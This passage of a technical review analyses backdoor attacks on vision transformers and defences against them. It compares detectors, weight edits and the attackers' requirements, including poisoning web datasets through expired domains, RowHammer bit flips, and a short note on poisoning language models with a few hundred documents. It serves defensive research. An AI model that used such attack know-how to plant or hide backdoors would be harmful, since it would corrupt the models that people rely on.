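|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 90.08 | 0.52 | 90.00 | 12.28 |
| BadNets | GTSRB | 94.89 | 1.22 | 93.89 | 7.09 |
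| BadNets | TinyImageNet | 95.80 | 35.25 | 98.60 | 57.36 |
| Reflection | CIFAR-10 | 90.00 | 16.80 | 79.10 | 33.10 |
| Reflection | GTSRB | 84.10 | 4.40 | 83.30 | 7.90 |
| Reflection | TinyImageNet | 90.90 | 12.30 | 5.10 | 1.10 |

With the BadNets trigger, the defence catches about as many triggered pictures on BiT as on the ViT, but it wrongly flags fewer clean pictures on the ViT. On this ViT, it wrongly flags less than 3% of clean pictures on the two easier datasets but 35% on TinyImageNet, which is too high for practical use. Doan and colleagues' statement that the rate for ViTs is below 3% therefore does not hold on TinyImageNet.

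The 35% also doesn't fit the method as described. At most 10% of the clean images used to set each limit can lie beyond it, so the two rules together should flag no more than 20% of them. Either this test used different limits, or the images used to set them differed from the test images.

Even a low rate of false alarms can be a burden when attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 pictures contain the BadNets trigger, the CIFAR-10 rates would produce about nine correct warnings and 52 false ones.

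The same counts can be used to clean a training set. Doan and colleagues trained a model on poisoned data for 50 epochs, used it to flag suspicious pictures, removed them and trained again. The ASR of BadNets on the retrained ViTs fell to chance level or below on all three datasets, and clean accuracy changed by less than a point. BiT lost 8.7 points of clean accuracy on TinyImageNet, probably because the filter also removed many clean pictures.

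The patch structure probably helps because, when PatchDrop removes part of a picture, the remaining patches still enter the ViT as the same tokens, and self-attention can gather information from any of them. In a CNN, filters that overlap the edge of a gap mix the blank area into their output, and later layers spread the disturbance. PatchShuffle was consistently effective on ViTs when the squares it shuffled were about as large as the model's patches, which would leave the content of most tokens intact and change only their order.

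### Finding and covering the trigger

Subramanya and colleagues try to locate the trigger with an interpretation map, which estimates how much each part of an image contributed to the prediction. For ViTs they use GradRollout, which multiplies the attention weights by the gradient of the predicted class's score and combines the results across layers. CNNs have no attention weights, so for them the researchers use Grad-CAM, which builds a map from the outputs of convolutional filters.

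The maps were tested on HTBA, the clean-label attack whose trigger never appears in the training images. They highlighted the trigger on ViTs, but on CNNs their brightest region missed it even when the attack had succeeded.

The defence covers the brightest region with a black square and runs the model again. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Model | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
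|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 79.04 | 76.94 | 61.40 | 16.40 |
| CaiT | 81.72 | 74.20 | 81.60 | 31.00 |
| PatchConv | 80.26 | 76.00 | 38.40 | 14.40 |
| VGG16 (CNN) | 71.59 | 58.95 | 55.00 | 49.00 |
| ResNet18 (CNN) | 66.67 | 55.37 | 41.80 | 42.60 |
| ResNet50 (CNN) | 73.94 | 63.53 | 34.80 | 37.20 |

On ViT-Base, blocking stopped nearly three-quarters of the successful attacks and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points. On the CNNs, it barely affected the attack and lowered clean accuracy by more than 10 points, although the square covers only 1.8% of the picture. Grad-CAM may well have highlighted the object itself, so that the square hid features the model needed to classify the image.

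The difference may come from the maps as much as from the models, because the two groups used different interpretation methods. PatchConv supports this reading, since it has attention only at the end and was still about as easy to defend as ViT-Base. Subramanya and colleagues also note that earlier work had found BadNets triggers in CNNs with interpretation maps. Their result for CNNs therefore applies to a harder case, where the trigger does not appear in the training data.

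The defender has to guess the size of the trigger. In a 2022 version of the paper, Subramanya and colleagues assume that the defender knows it roughly, and put the usual size at 2–5% of the picture. Their main test used a 30×30-pixel square, the same size as the trigger. When they varied the square from 10 to 70 pixels across, the ASR was always lower than without the defence, and lowest when the square matched the trigger's size.

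Blocking did little against WaNet, which warps the whole image. It lowered the ASR on ViT-Base from 41.8% to 36.0%, while covering a random region lowered it to 39.6%.

Subramanya and colleagues also used the maps during training to cover the most influential part of each image, so that the model would learn to rely on larger areas. With blocking at test time as well, the ASR of HTBA fell to 12.6%. In another version, they dropped the tokens for that region instead of covering it, since a ViT can process a shorter sequence. The ASR was then 42.0% before test-time blocking and 8.0% after.

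The comparison with the token-dropping model may not be fair, because the researchers seem to have tested it on six pairs of classes instead of ten, and the ASR varied widely between pairs. The other models' scores are multiples of 0.2%, as expected from 500 test pictures, 50 from each of 10 source classes. The token-dropping model's accuracy on source-class pictures was 88.33% before blocking and 82.67% after, which fits 300 pictures but not 500.

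All of these models learned the backdoor only in their last layer, because the other layers were frozen. The maps might look different in a ViT whose attention layers were also trained on poisoned data.

### General defences tested on ViTs

Dong (2025), in *Compliance Vulnerabilities and Test-time Governance in Transformers*, used BackdoorBench to compare several general defences on ViTs. Four of them change the model:

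- Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean pictures, then fine-tunes the model.
- Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for the smallest pattern that sends any picture to that class. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor, and the defender can use it to retrain the model.
- Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data and trains the original to match the copy's internal activity.
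- Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) removes neurons for which a small disturbance easily sets off the backdoor.

The table shows the ASR that remained on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The last column is Dong's own method.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-Pruning | Neural Cleanse | NAD | ANP | Dong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.77 | 48.30 | 99.69 | 5.31 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Blended image | 99.68 | 99.17 | 95.26 | 87.57 | 1.03 | 4.61 |
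| SIG (wave pattern) | 92.77 | 27.59 | 91.58 | 9.22 | 0.00 | 7.35 |
| WaNet | 80.95 | 0.51 | 6.93 | 17.35 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| DBIA | 99.94 | 63.74 | 10.70 | 35.60 | 5.26 | 9.72 |

Of the four general defences, only ANP worked against all five attacks, and it reduced clean accuracy by 6 to 16 points. The other three were inconsistent. For example, Neural Cleanse did nothing against BadNets on CIFAR-10 but reduced its attack success rate from 95.89% to zero on GTSRB.

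These results don't include CNNs, so they can't show that the defences work worse on ViTs than on CNNs. The evidence for that claim comes from BackdoorBench itself. The benchmark doesn't show ViTs to be vulnerable to every attack, however. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* left out one attack, which hides its trigger in the image's low frequencies, because its attack success rate (ASR) was below 5% on every available ViT.

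Subramanya and colleagues also tried STRIP, an older detector that blends each incoming picture with clean ones. If the model's prediction hardly changes, the picture probably contains a trigger. On ImageNet, clean and triggered pictures had scores too similar to tell them apart on several models, including ResNets, so the problem is not specific to ViTs.

### Reading the prediction layer by layer

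Dong's own method computes class scores from the [CLS] token at every layer of a ViT. On clean images, the correct class scored gradually higher and ranked first only in the last layers, whereas on triggered images the target class dominated from the first few layers onward.

The method therefore penalises classes that score highly in too many layers. It borrows the idea from text search, where a word that appears in every document is little use for telling them apart. Let $q_j(c)$ be the score of class $c$ after layer $j$, $w_j$ a weight that increases with depth, $N$ the number of layers and $n_c$ the number of layers in which the class scores above average. The final score is essentially

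$$s_c=\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{N}w_j\,q_j(c)\Big)\,\log\frac{N}{1+n_c}$$

(Dong describes the second factor as logarithmic but omits the logarithm from the printed equation.)

In a 12-layer ViT, a class that scores above average in only three layers gets a factor of $\log(12/4)$, or about 1.1. A class that scores above average in all 12 gets $\log(12/13)$, or about −0.08, so it is very unlikely to rank first, however high its scores are.

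The method requires no clean data or retraining. It reduced clean accuracy by less than two points in most tests on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but by up to 6.6 points on TinyImageNet. This may happen because the method also penalises a correct class that the model recognises early.

Dong reports that PatchDrop has a poor trade-off between accuracy and security. On CIFAR-10, removing 10% of the patches lowered the ASR of BadNets only from 93.77% to 90.94%. Removing 90% lowered it to 30.28%, with clean accuracy at 58.40%. But Dong classified each picture after dropping patches, whereas Doan and colleagues use many random drops to detect the trigger. In a comparison of detection, Dong's method does better than PatchDrop, catching 98.5% to 100% of BadNets pictures. The PatchDrop figures in that comparison are identical to those of Doan and colleagues, so they are probably not an independent test of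 PatchDrop.

Neither Doan and colleagues nor Subramanya and colleagues report an attack designed to evade their own defence. Dong includes DBIA as an "adaptive" attack, but DBIA appeared in 2021, four years before Dong's thesis, so it could not have been adapted to the thesis's defence. High detection rates against attacks that predate a defence are weak evidence that it would detect an attack by someone who knows how it works.

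### How the four categories of attack fared

Attack papers have the reverse problem, because the attack's designers usually choose which defences to test it against. They can also choose which version of the attack to test and when the inspection happens.

Yuan and colleagues tested BadViT, a patch-level attack, against PatchDrop, but their account of the results is contradictory. They write that PatchDrop wrongly flags clean pictures, yet their table lists true-negative rates near 99%. A true-negative rate is normally the share of clean pictures that a detector leaves alone, so these figures mean about 1% false alarms. The confusion may come from Doan and colleagues, who define the rate in the usual way in their text but call it the "clean-sample mis-detection rate" in a figure caption. If the table uses the normal definition, false alarms are not a reason to think that PatchDrop fails against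 BadViT.

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* describes AIBA and MEGATRON as adaptive attacks, designed to avoid defences that look for unusual attention. Their triggers, like PASTA's, should be hard to find with a map built from attention weights. BadViT's trigger is the easiest case for such a defence, so detecting it would not show that the defence could find a trigger designed to attract no attention.

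**Token-level attacks.** Yang and colleagues ran their detectors on SWARM only with the switch off, so they did not test any defence during an attack. A customer cannot install a defence inside the provider's model, but may still be able to use PatchDrop and PatchShuffle, which need only the predicted labels. The customer would upload several altered copies of each picture and compare the labels. Whether this would expose SWARM's faint noise is unknown.

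**Multi-trigger attacks.** Li and colleagues tested the parallel version of MTBA, which puts ten triggers in one training set, against four detectors of backdoored models: Neural Cleanse, MMBD, UMD and RNP-U. All four did well when the triggers shared a target class. With next-class and random-class labels, their scores fell by nearly 50% and 40%, and none of them identified the target classes. Neural Cleanse, for example, fails because it searches for a class that is unusually easy to reach, and no class stands out when every class is a target.

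They also tried to remove the backdoors with 500 clean images, using plain fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD, ANP and ABM, a defence that exploits interactions between triggers. The table gives the average remaining ASR in per cent. These averages are calculated from the results for the ten individual triggers because a few of the averages printed in the paper do not match those results.

| Removal method | Shared target | Next class | Random class |
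|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2 | 82.4 | 87.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 78.7 | 68.2 | 86.3 |
| Fine-Pruning | 65.1 | 64.3 | 80.1 |
| NAD | 30.8 | 53.5 | 62.9 |
| ABM | 25.7 | 48.7 | 66.2 |
| ANP | 9.7 | 67.5 | 79.1 |

ANP was by far the best method when the triggers shared a target, although SIG still worked 42.86% of the time in that setting. ANP was one of the worst methods when the triggers did not share a target. It also lowered clean accuracy by about seven to nine points.

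These results are probably weak evidence about ViTs. Li and colleagues ran their closer analysis of Neural Cleanse on a ResNet-18. The models in the removal tests were probably CNNs too, because their clean accuracy before any defence was 93% to 94%, which matches the CNNs in the other experiments, whereas the ViTs scored about 98%. The tests also left out PatchDrop, PatchShuffle and blocking.

Dong's results suggest that several defences can suppress the data-free attack DBIA, with some loss of accuracy. DF-LoGiT, which is also data-free, withstood defences better. Shen and colleagues used DeiT-Small to test the version of DF-LoGiT that needs any two of three patches to be present.

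| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR, two patches (%) | ASR, three patches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.88 | 98.30 | 100.00 |
| Fine-Pruning | 79.55 | 92.51 | 100.00 |
| PatchDrop and PatchShuffle | 76.07 | 93.14 | 100.00 |
| Blocking the brightest region | 78.58 | 14.38 | 98.82 |

Fine-Pruning failed against DF-LoGiT because it removes inactive neurons, and the neurons the attack uses are among the most active on clean pictures. Neural Cleanse flagged the class "pencil sharpener" instead of "goldfish", and the pattern it reconstructed made the model assign only 0.03% of pictures to the class. Limiting the pattern to 2% of the picture did not help.

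Shen and colleagues conclude that DF-LoGiT is robust, but the method of Subramanya and colleagues stopped most attacks that used two patches, because covering one leaves too few to activate the backdoor. With three patches, two remain and the attack still works. A defender could cover several regions instead, but this would further reduce clean accuracy. Shen and colleagues report these defence tests only for the two-of-three version. The simpler one-patch version has no spare trigger and might be much easier to block.

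### The direction of a backdoor inside the model

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* studies what a backdoor looks like inside the network. The researchers took backdoored ViTs from BackdoorBench and compared each model's internal values on pairs of pictures, identical except for the trigger. With $h^l(x)$ for the values in layer $l$, the average difference over $n$ pairs is

$$r^l=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h^l(T(x_i))-h^l(x_i)\big)$$

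They call this vector the backdoor direction. It can cover all the tokens or only [CLS].

A difference between clean and triggered pictures could be a side effect, so they intervened to test whether the direction controls the backdoor. If it does, adding it to the tokens of clean pictures should imitate the trigger. Across 33 models with an ASR of at least 90%, adding it to all tokens made the models assign 93.7% of clean pictures to the target class, and adding it to [CLS] alone did so for 67.6%. Subtracting it from all tokens of triggered pictures restored the original class for 53.8% of them, compared with 2.1% without the intervention.

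They also removed the direction from the weights. If $W$ is a matrix whose output a layer adds to the tokens, and $r$ has length 1, the new matrix is

$$W_{\text{new}}=W-rr^{\top}W$$

The layer then writes nothing along $r$, and what it writes at right angles to $r$ is unchanged. The average ASR over the 33 models fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while average clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The models also assigned 64.7% of triggered pictures to their original class. The main exception was the blended-image trigger on CIFAR-100, where one model still had an ASR of 53.9%.

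This is good evidence that a learned backdoor depends heavily on one direction. But the direction sometimes contains more than the trigger. In a CIFAR-100 model with the Trojan trigger, the edit reduced the ASR from 99.7% to zero, but it also reduced accuracy on genuine target-class pictures from 90% to zero. Overall accuracy fell by only 1.5 points because the target class makes up 1% of the test set. In another model, with the BPP trigger, which slightly reduces the number of colours, accuracy on the target class fell from 73% to 38%. Anyone who uses this kind of edit should check accuracy on the target class separately.

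The method is a research tool and not yet a defence, because calculating the direction requires the trigger. A defender would first have to reconstruct the trigger, which Neural Cleanse failed to do for DF-LoGiT.

### Differences between triggers

The researchers then repeated the intervention layer by layer. For fixed, visible triggers such as BadNets and the blended image, adding the direction to all tokens worked from the earliest layers, but adding it to [CLS] worked only in later layers. The parts of such a trigger look different from each other, so the model probably has to detect them separately before it can combine them. The traces of three fainter triggers, WaNet, BPP and ISSBA, reached [CLS] earlier, and the researchers suggest that this is because the model can detect them in each token independently. A smaller test with BadNets and WaNet on DeiT-Small and Swin-Small gave similar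 results. Swin has no [CLS], so the test used the average of all its tokens instead.

These results are hard to reconcile with Dong's finding that the target class dominates the [CLS] scores from the first few layers. The discrepancy may arise because Dong applied the final classification step to early layers. The model never learned to classify from those layers, so the scores may not reflect information about the trigger that the network uses.

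Trained and calculated backdoors can write their signal into the [CLS] token at different depths. DF-LoGiT, whose backdoor is calculated, does so in the first layer, whereas the models trained on BadNets did so in much later layers. A defence tuned to one pattern might miss the other.

The researchers also made untargeted adversarial examples from clean pictures. In a CIFAR-100 model with BPP, 41% of them ended up in the target class, and the changes inside the model resembled the backdoor direction. With the blended image, only 0.2% ended up there. An ordinary adversarial search therefore seems able to rediscover some faint triggers, but not large visible ones, which lie outside the small changes the search is allowed to make. When the search started from triggered pictures, roughly 20% to 50% returned to their original class, and the internal changes ran against the backdoor direction.

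### Searching the weights without a trigger

The same paper proposes a detector that needs neither the trigger nor any images. A ViT's classification head stores one vector for each class, and the detector measures how strongly the weights in the first few layers align with each vector. This alignment is normally weak in early layers. If one class stands out from the rest by more than three standard deviations, the detector flags the model and names that class as the probable target. The test takes about a minute per model.

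The detector easily found WaNet and BPP, but ISSBA was borderline and patch triggers such as Trojan went undetected. The blocking defence has nearly the opposite strengths, since it can find a patch but does little against WaNet, so a defender might use both. The main results cover only backdoored models, so it is unclear how often the detector would wrongly flag a clean one. The researchers also expect that an attacker with full control of training could evade the detector fairly easily.

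## What each kind of attacker needs and what the attack costs

Researchers who test backdoor attacks on ViTs assume the attacker already has something a real attacker would have to obtain, such as the ability to add training data, a job at a model market or access to the machine that runs the model. They then measure what the attacker can do with it, so most of the effort they report is for work on the attacker's own computer and excludes the effort of gaining access.

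The first four rows of the table give the assumptions behind each attack. The next two give figures from the experiments, with notes where a paper describes a cost without giving a figure or does not report it. The last row gives a check that could expose the attack.

| | BadViT | MTBA | SWARM | DBIA | TrojViT | DF-LoGiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Data contributor | One or more data contributors | Cloud provider | Insider at a model market | Service provider or model publisher | Model publisher |
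| Knowledge of the model | Full | No access to the victim's model | Full | Full | Full, plus the weights' place in memory for bit flips | Full |
| Data | Part of the pre-training set | Part of the training set | Customer's 800 training images | 2,000 unrelated images | 384 test images | None |
| Control of training | None | None | Full control of prompt tuning | Fine-tunes the finished model | None over the original training | None |
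| Amount altered | 2,560 to 128,000 images | 100 to 5,000 images, shared by ten triggers | Prompts and one extra token | 0.03% to 5.9% of weights | 84 to 292 weights (345 to 1,250 bits) | "Very small fraction" of weights (description only) |
| Computation | 20 epochs to make the trigger; time not reported | Victim does the training | 100 epochs; time not reported | 4 to 449 seconds to plant, on one graphics card | One graphics card; time not reported | 2.7 to 43.6 milliseconds, on one graphics card |
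| Possible check | Inspect images and class sizes | Inspect images and labels | Test the live service | Compare the file with the original | Compare the weights in memory with a trusted file | Compare the file with the original |

The figures for BadViT and TrojViT come from ImageNet, and those for MTBA from CIFAR-10. The smallest amounts of data did not always give a reliable attack. For example, most of MTBA's triggers worked poorly with ten images per trigger. Two later patch-level attacks, AIBA and PASTA, require control of the whole training process, so users would mainly encounter them in models trained by someone else.

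### Access against quantity

A data contributor needs the least access. BadViT's attacker must know the model's parameters, but these are easy to get when the victim fine-tunes a public ViT. Yuan and colleagues attacked the official DeiT models, whose weights anyone can download.

In return, the attacker has to get thousands of altered images into the dataset, and the victim has to train on them. The attacker can't control how long the victim trains, and training for too long lowers clean accuracy. Yuan and colleagues also optimised the trigger on the ImageNet training set, although their threat model gives the attacker only part of the pre-training data. Their main results don't show how well the attack would work with a trigger made from a small sample.

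Weight editing needs few images or none, and the attacker does not have to wait for anyone to train a model. DF-LoGiT is much faster than DBIA, but speed hardly matters to an attacker who edits a file once. The main difficulty is getting someone to use the altered model, and neither paper measures how hard that is.

Poisoned training and data-free attacks don't differ much in computation either. Lv and colleagues estimate that ordinary BadNets fine-tuning on DeiT takes 164 seconds, and that DBIA, which doesn't need the original data, takes 166 seconds, including the time to generate the trigger.

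A service provider that runs a model for its customers can already return any label it likes, so it has little need for a backdoor. The service-provider scenarios make more sense for an employee who can change the prompts or weights but not the surrounding software, or for a provider that wants its false answers to look like ordinary model errors.

SWARM's provider also needs someone else to add the trigger before an image reaches the service, because Yang and colleagues assume that the provider cannot control the images customers submit. In their example, the attacker turns on the switch and a self-driving car then responds to a trigger in the scene. But the trigger in their experiments is faint noise covering the whole image, so the attacker would have to alter the camera's output rather than place an object beside the road.

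### Why attack success rates do not form a ranking

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* used public ViT-Base models from BackdoorBench, some of which reached an attack success rate (ASR) of only about 40% to 70% at a 1% poisoning rate. BadViT reached 95.25% at a 0.2% poisoning rate, so it seems to be more effective with less poisoned data.

BadViT used more images despite its lower percentage, since 0.2% of ImageNet is 2,560 images and 1% of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 is 500. It also used an optimised trigger, a much smaller ViT and different training settings, so the two results can't show which of these differences made its ASR higher.

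An ASR also means little without the trigger's success rate on the unaltered model. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zheng and colleagues, TrojViT's triggers sent 24% to 39% of images to the target class before any bits changed. DBIA's triggers sent 7% to 10%, about the rate expected by chance. Altering the weights raised both attacks above 99% on a ViT and a DeiT, which was a larger increase for DBIA.

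The requirements of a single attack also vary. On CIFAR-10, TrojViT needed 492 bit flips and a one-patch trigger to reach 99.96% on DeiT-Tiny. On ViT-Base it used 1,135 flips and nine patches to reach 99.56%. Either figure alone would be misleading as a measure of what TrojViT requires. A fair ranking would have to test every attack with the same model, dataset, trigger size and training budget, and report the ASR at several amounts of poisoning.

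### How many poisoned images an attack needs

An attacker can sometimes make up for fewer poisoned images with a stronger trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated this trade-off for a very simple two-class model. The attacker adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ to a share $\pi$ of the examples in one class and relabels them as the other class.

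Suppose first that the model's internal features are fixed and it learns only a linear rule on top of them. Poisoning tilts that rule towards the trigger by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. At test time, the trigger moves an input a distance $\alpha$ in the same direction, so its total effect grows as $\pi\alpha^2$. A model that can learn a new feature instead builds a detector for the trigger, whose effect grows as $\pi\alpha^4$. To keep the ASR constant when $\pi$ is small, the attacker therefore needs

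$$\alpha_{\text{fixed}}\propto \pi^{-1/2},\qquad \alpha_{\text{learned}}\propto \pi^{-1/4}$$

If the attacker cuts the poisoned share by a factor of 100, the trigger must be 10 times stronger in the first case but only about 3.2 times in the second. The change in clean accuracy shrinks with $\pi^2$ in both cases, so at low poisoning rates a defender gets almost no warning from it. In experiments on synthetic data, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a weaker trigger was enough against networks that learned their features, at every poisoning rate.

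Seddik and Seddik did not test ViTs, so their exponents can't be used to calculate what the attacks in the table require. But their result suggests that experiments that train only a ViT's last layer, like the main comparison by Subramanya and colleagues, may underestimate the risk to a victim who trains the whole network.

The calculation also assumes unlimited training data, so it can relate trigger strength to the poisoned share but cannot show whether the share or the absolute number of poisoned examples matters more. For language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number mattered. The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents on every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models trained on proportionally more clean text, but 100 documents were not enough. None of the ViT experiments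 discussed above kept the number of poisoned images fixed while increasing the clean data, so applying this result to ViTs would be a guess.

Recent work on models that take both images and text gives some evidence about vision. In *Phantasia* (2026), 1,000 poisoned examples gave an ASR of 73.07% when the model answered questions about images and 20.42% when it wrote captions. With 3,000 examples, the rates were 73.27% and 20.51%. Tripling the number of poisoned examples barely raised either rate, so the low ASR on captions must have another cause. The attack could need far fewer than 1,000 examples, which was the smallest number tested.

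*BackdoorVLM* (2025) found a larger effect at low poisoning rates. On LLaVA-1.5, the image triggers that performed poorly at 1% all became reliable at about 5%, though the effect on ordinary performance varied. Both results would fit a threshold beyond which the model has learned the trigger and more poisoning adds little. The plain white patch on DeiT-T, for example, failed at 1% but not at 2%.

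### Buying a place in the training data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measures how feasible it is to get an attacker's images into a training set, a step that most attack papers assume. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions or labels, and each user downloads the images separately. When a website's domain name expires, an attacker can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses. Later users download the attacker's images with the old captions or labels.

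For $60 a year, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 of its 408 million captioned images. That is 16 times as many images as the 2,560 in BadViT's smallest test, but as a share of the dataset it is one-twentieth as large. Whether $60 would be enough for a similar backdoor depends on whether the number or the share of images matters, which is unsettled.

The attacker cannot change the captions, but this may not be a serious obstacle. They can buy addresses whose captions already name the target class and replace those images with triggered pictures of other things, which has the same effect as relabelling. This would be harder in a small dataset, where few of the images for sale would belong to the target class. For $1,000, an attacker could buy at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a dataset of about 100,000 images of celebrity faces, but those roughly 600 images might be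 spread over many people.

To test whether such poisoning would work, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a ViT-based model on it. They tried to make the model misclassify one chosen image and succeeded 60% of the time. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe and succeeded more than 90% of the time. The tests show that a ViT can learn an attacker's association from only 0.00025% of a web-scale dataset, even when the attacker can't control the captions. However, neither attack was a backdoor, because neither used a trigger that would work on new images.

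People still download these datasets. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded the requests, without serving any poisoned images. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. New datasets are vulnerable too. When COYO-700M came out in August 2022, domains hosting at least 0.1% of its images were already for sale for under $1,000, because collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year.

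A dataset's publisher can prevent this attack by including a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. Six of the ten datasets adopted the integrity checks that Carlini and colleagues recommended. But a hash check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. By August 2022, about 183 million images in LAION-400M no longer closely matched the originals, so an exact check would have discarded at least 45% of the dataset. Hashes are also useless if the download software doesn't check them, and nearly all third-party tools for the two face datasets with hashes didn't.

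These prices are from 2023, and the domains for sale will have changed. They also apply only to datasets that users assemble from web addresses. For someone who fine-tunes a ViT on their own photographs, the risk depends on who can add to the collection.

### Getting an altered model into use

Shen and colleagues assume that DF-LoGiT's attacker downloads a public ViT, edits it and publishes the altered copy on a model hub. In their experiments, they edited and tested three models from timm, a public collection, on their own computer. This shows that the edit works, but not that anyone would download the copy.

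An attacker could replace the original file or upload an altered copy under another name. Replacing the file requires an insider, like the one in DBIA, or a stolen account, and the altered model then has the original's reputation. Anyone can upload a copy, but the copy has to attract its own users.

The right defence also depends on the route. If the developer publishes a hash of the original file somewhere the attacker can't change it, users can detect a replacement that differs by even one bit. A hash does not help with a copy under another name, because the attacker can publish a matching hash for it. It also can't reveal a backdoor that the original developer planted before release. Shen and colleagues recommend stronger checks on a model's origin and integrity, and an audit of third-party models before high-impact use, but they do not estimate how often hubs or users already do this.

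### Changing bits in memory

TrojViT's attacker can use RowHammer to change the weights without accessing the model file. This would be more useful to someone who can run programs on the same machine but has no permission to change the model, because a provider that owns the server could rewrite the weights directly.

Zheng and colleagues did not run a hardware test. They cite a 2016 attack as evidence that an attacker can flip any chosen bit, and a 2020 review as evidence that error correction does not stop RowHammer. Both sources are too old to show whether these claims hold for memory sold in 2026.

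The attack is demanding because it requires 345 bit flips. If each flip independently succeeded 99% of the time, the chance that all of them would succeed is only about 3%. At 99.9%, it would be 71%. The attack might still work with some flips missing, but Zheng and colleagues do not report how many can fail. The flips are also concentrated in 84 weights, so the attacker has to change about four specific bits in each one. The experiments used eight-bit weights, and a model stored in a different format would need different flips.

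RowHammer changes the copy of the weights in memory and leaves the file on disk alone, so a defender can compare the running weights with a trusted file at intervals, or reload the model from it. Zheng and colleagues propose another defence, which stores the classification layer as several smaller matrices instead of one. On DeiT-Small, this raised the number of weights the attacker must change from 213 to 320, but the attack still sent 75.31% of triggered images to the target class, down from 99.96%.

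### Evidence of attacks in real use

None of these studies documents a backdoored ViT in real use.

Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks on datasets, but only for attacks using domains that had changed owner and now served different images. In CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images, they checked every domain with more than ten images. One matched, but it served only advertisements and belonged to a company that buys expired domains. They found no malicious domain in LAION-400M either.

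The LAION-400M search could easily have missed an attack. About 4.2 million domains had at least one changed image, and the researchers examined a few thousand of them. If an attacker owned 100 of those domains, a random sample of 3,000 would have only a 7% chance of including any of them. The researchers also examined the 700 domains with the most changed images, which improves the odds of finding an attack, since an attacker would prefer domains that host many images. The search ended in 2022 and could not have detected poisoned images that were in a dataset from the start.

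The lack of known cases is some evidence against frequent, careless attacks, which someone would probably have noticed. It is much weaker evidence against careful ones, because a backdoored ViT passes ordinary accuracy tests and a user who sees one strange label will usually take it for a normal mistake. Scanning the ViTs on public hubs would provide better evidence. The weight-based detector in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* is fast enough for a large scan, but it misses patch triggers, so a scan that found nothing would not show that the models are free of backdoors.
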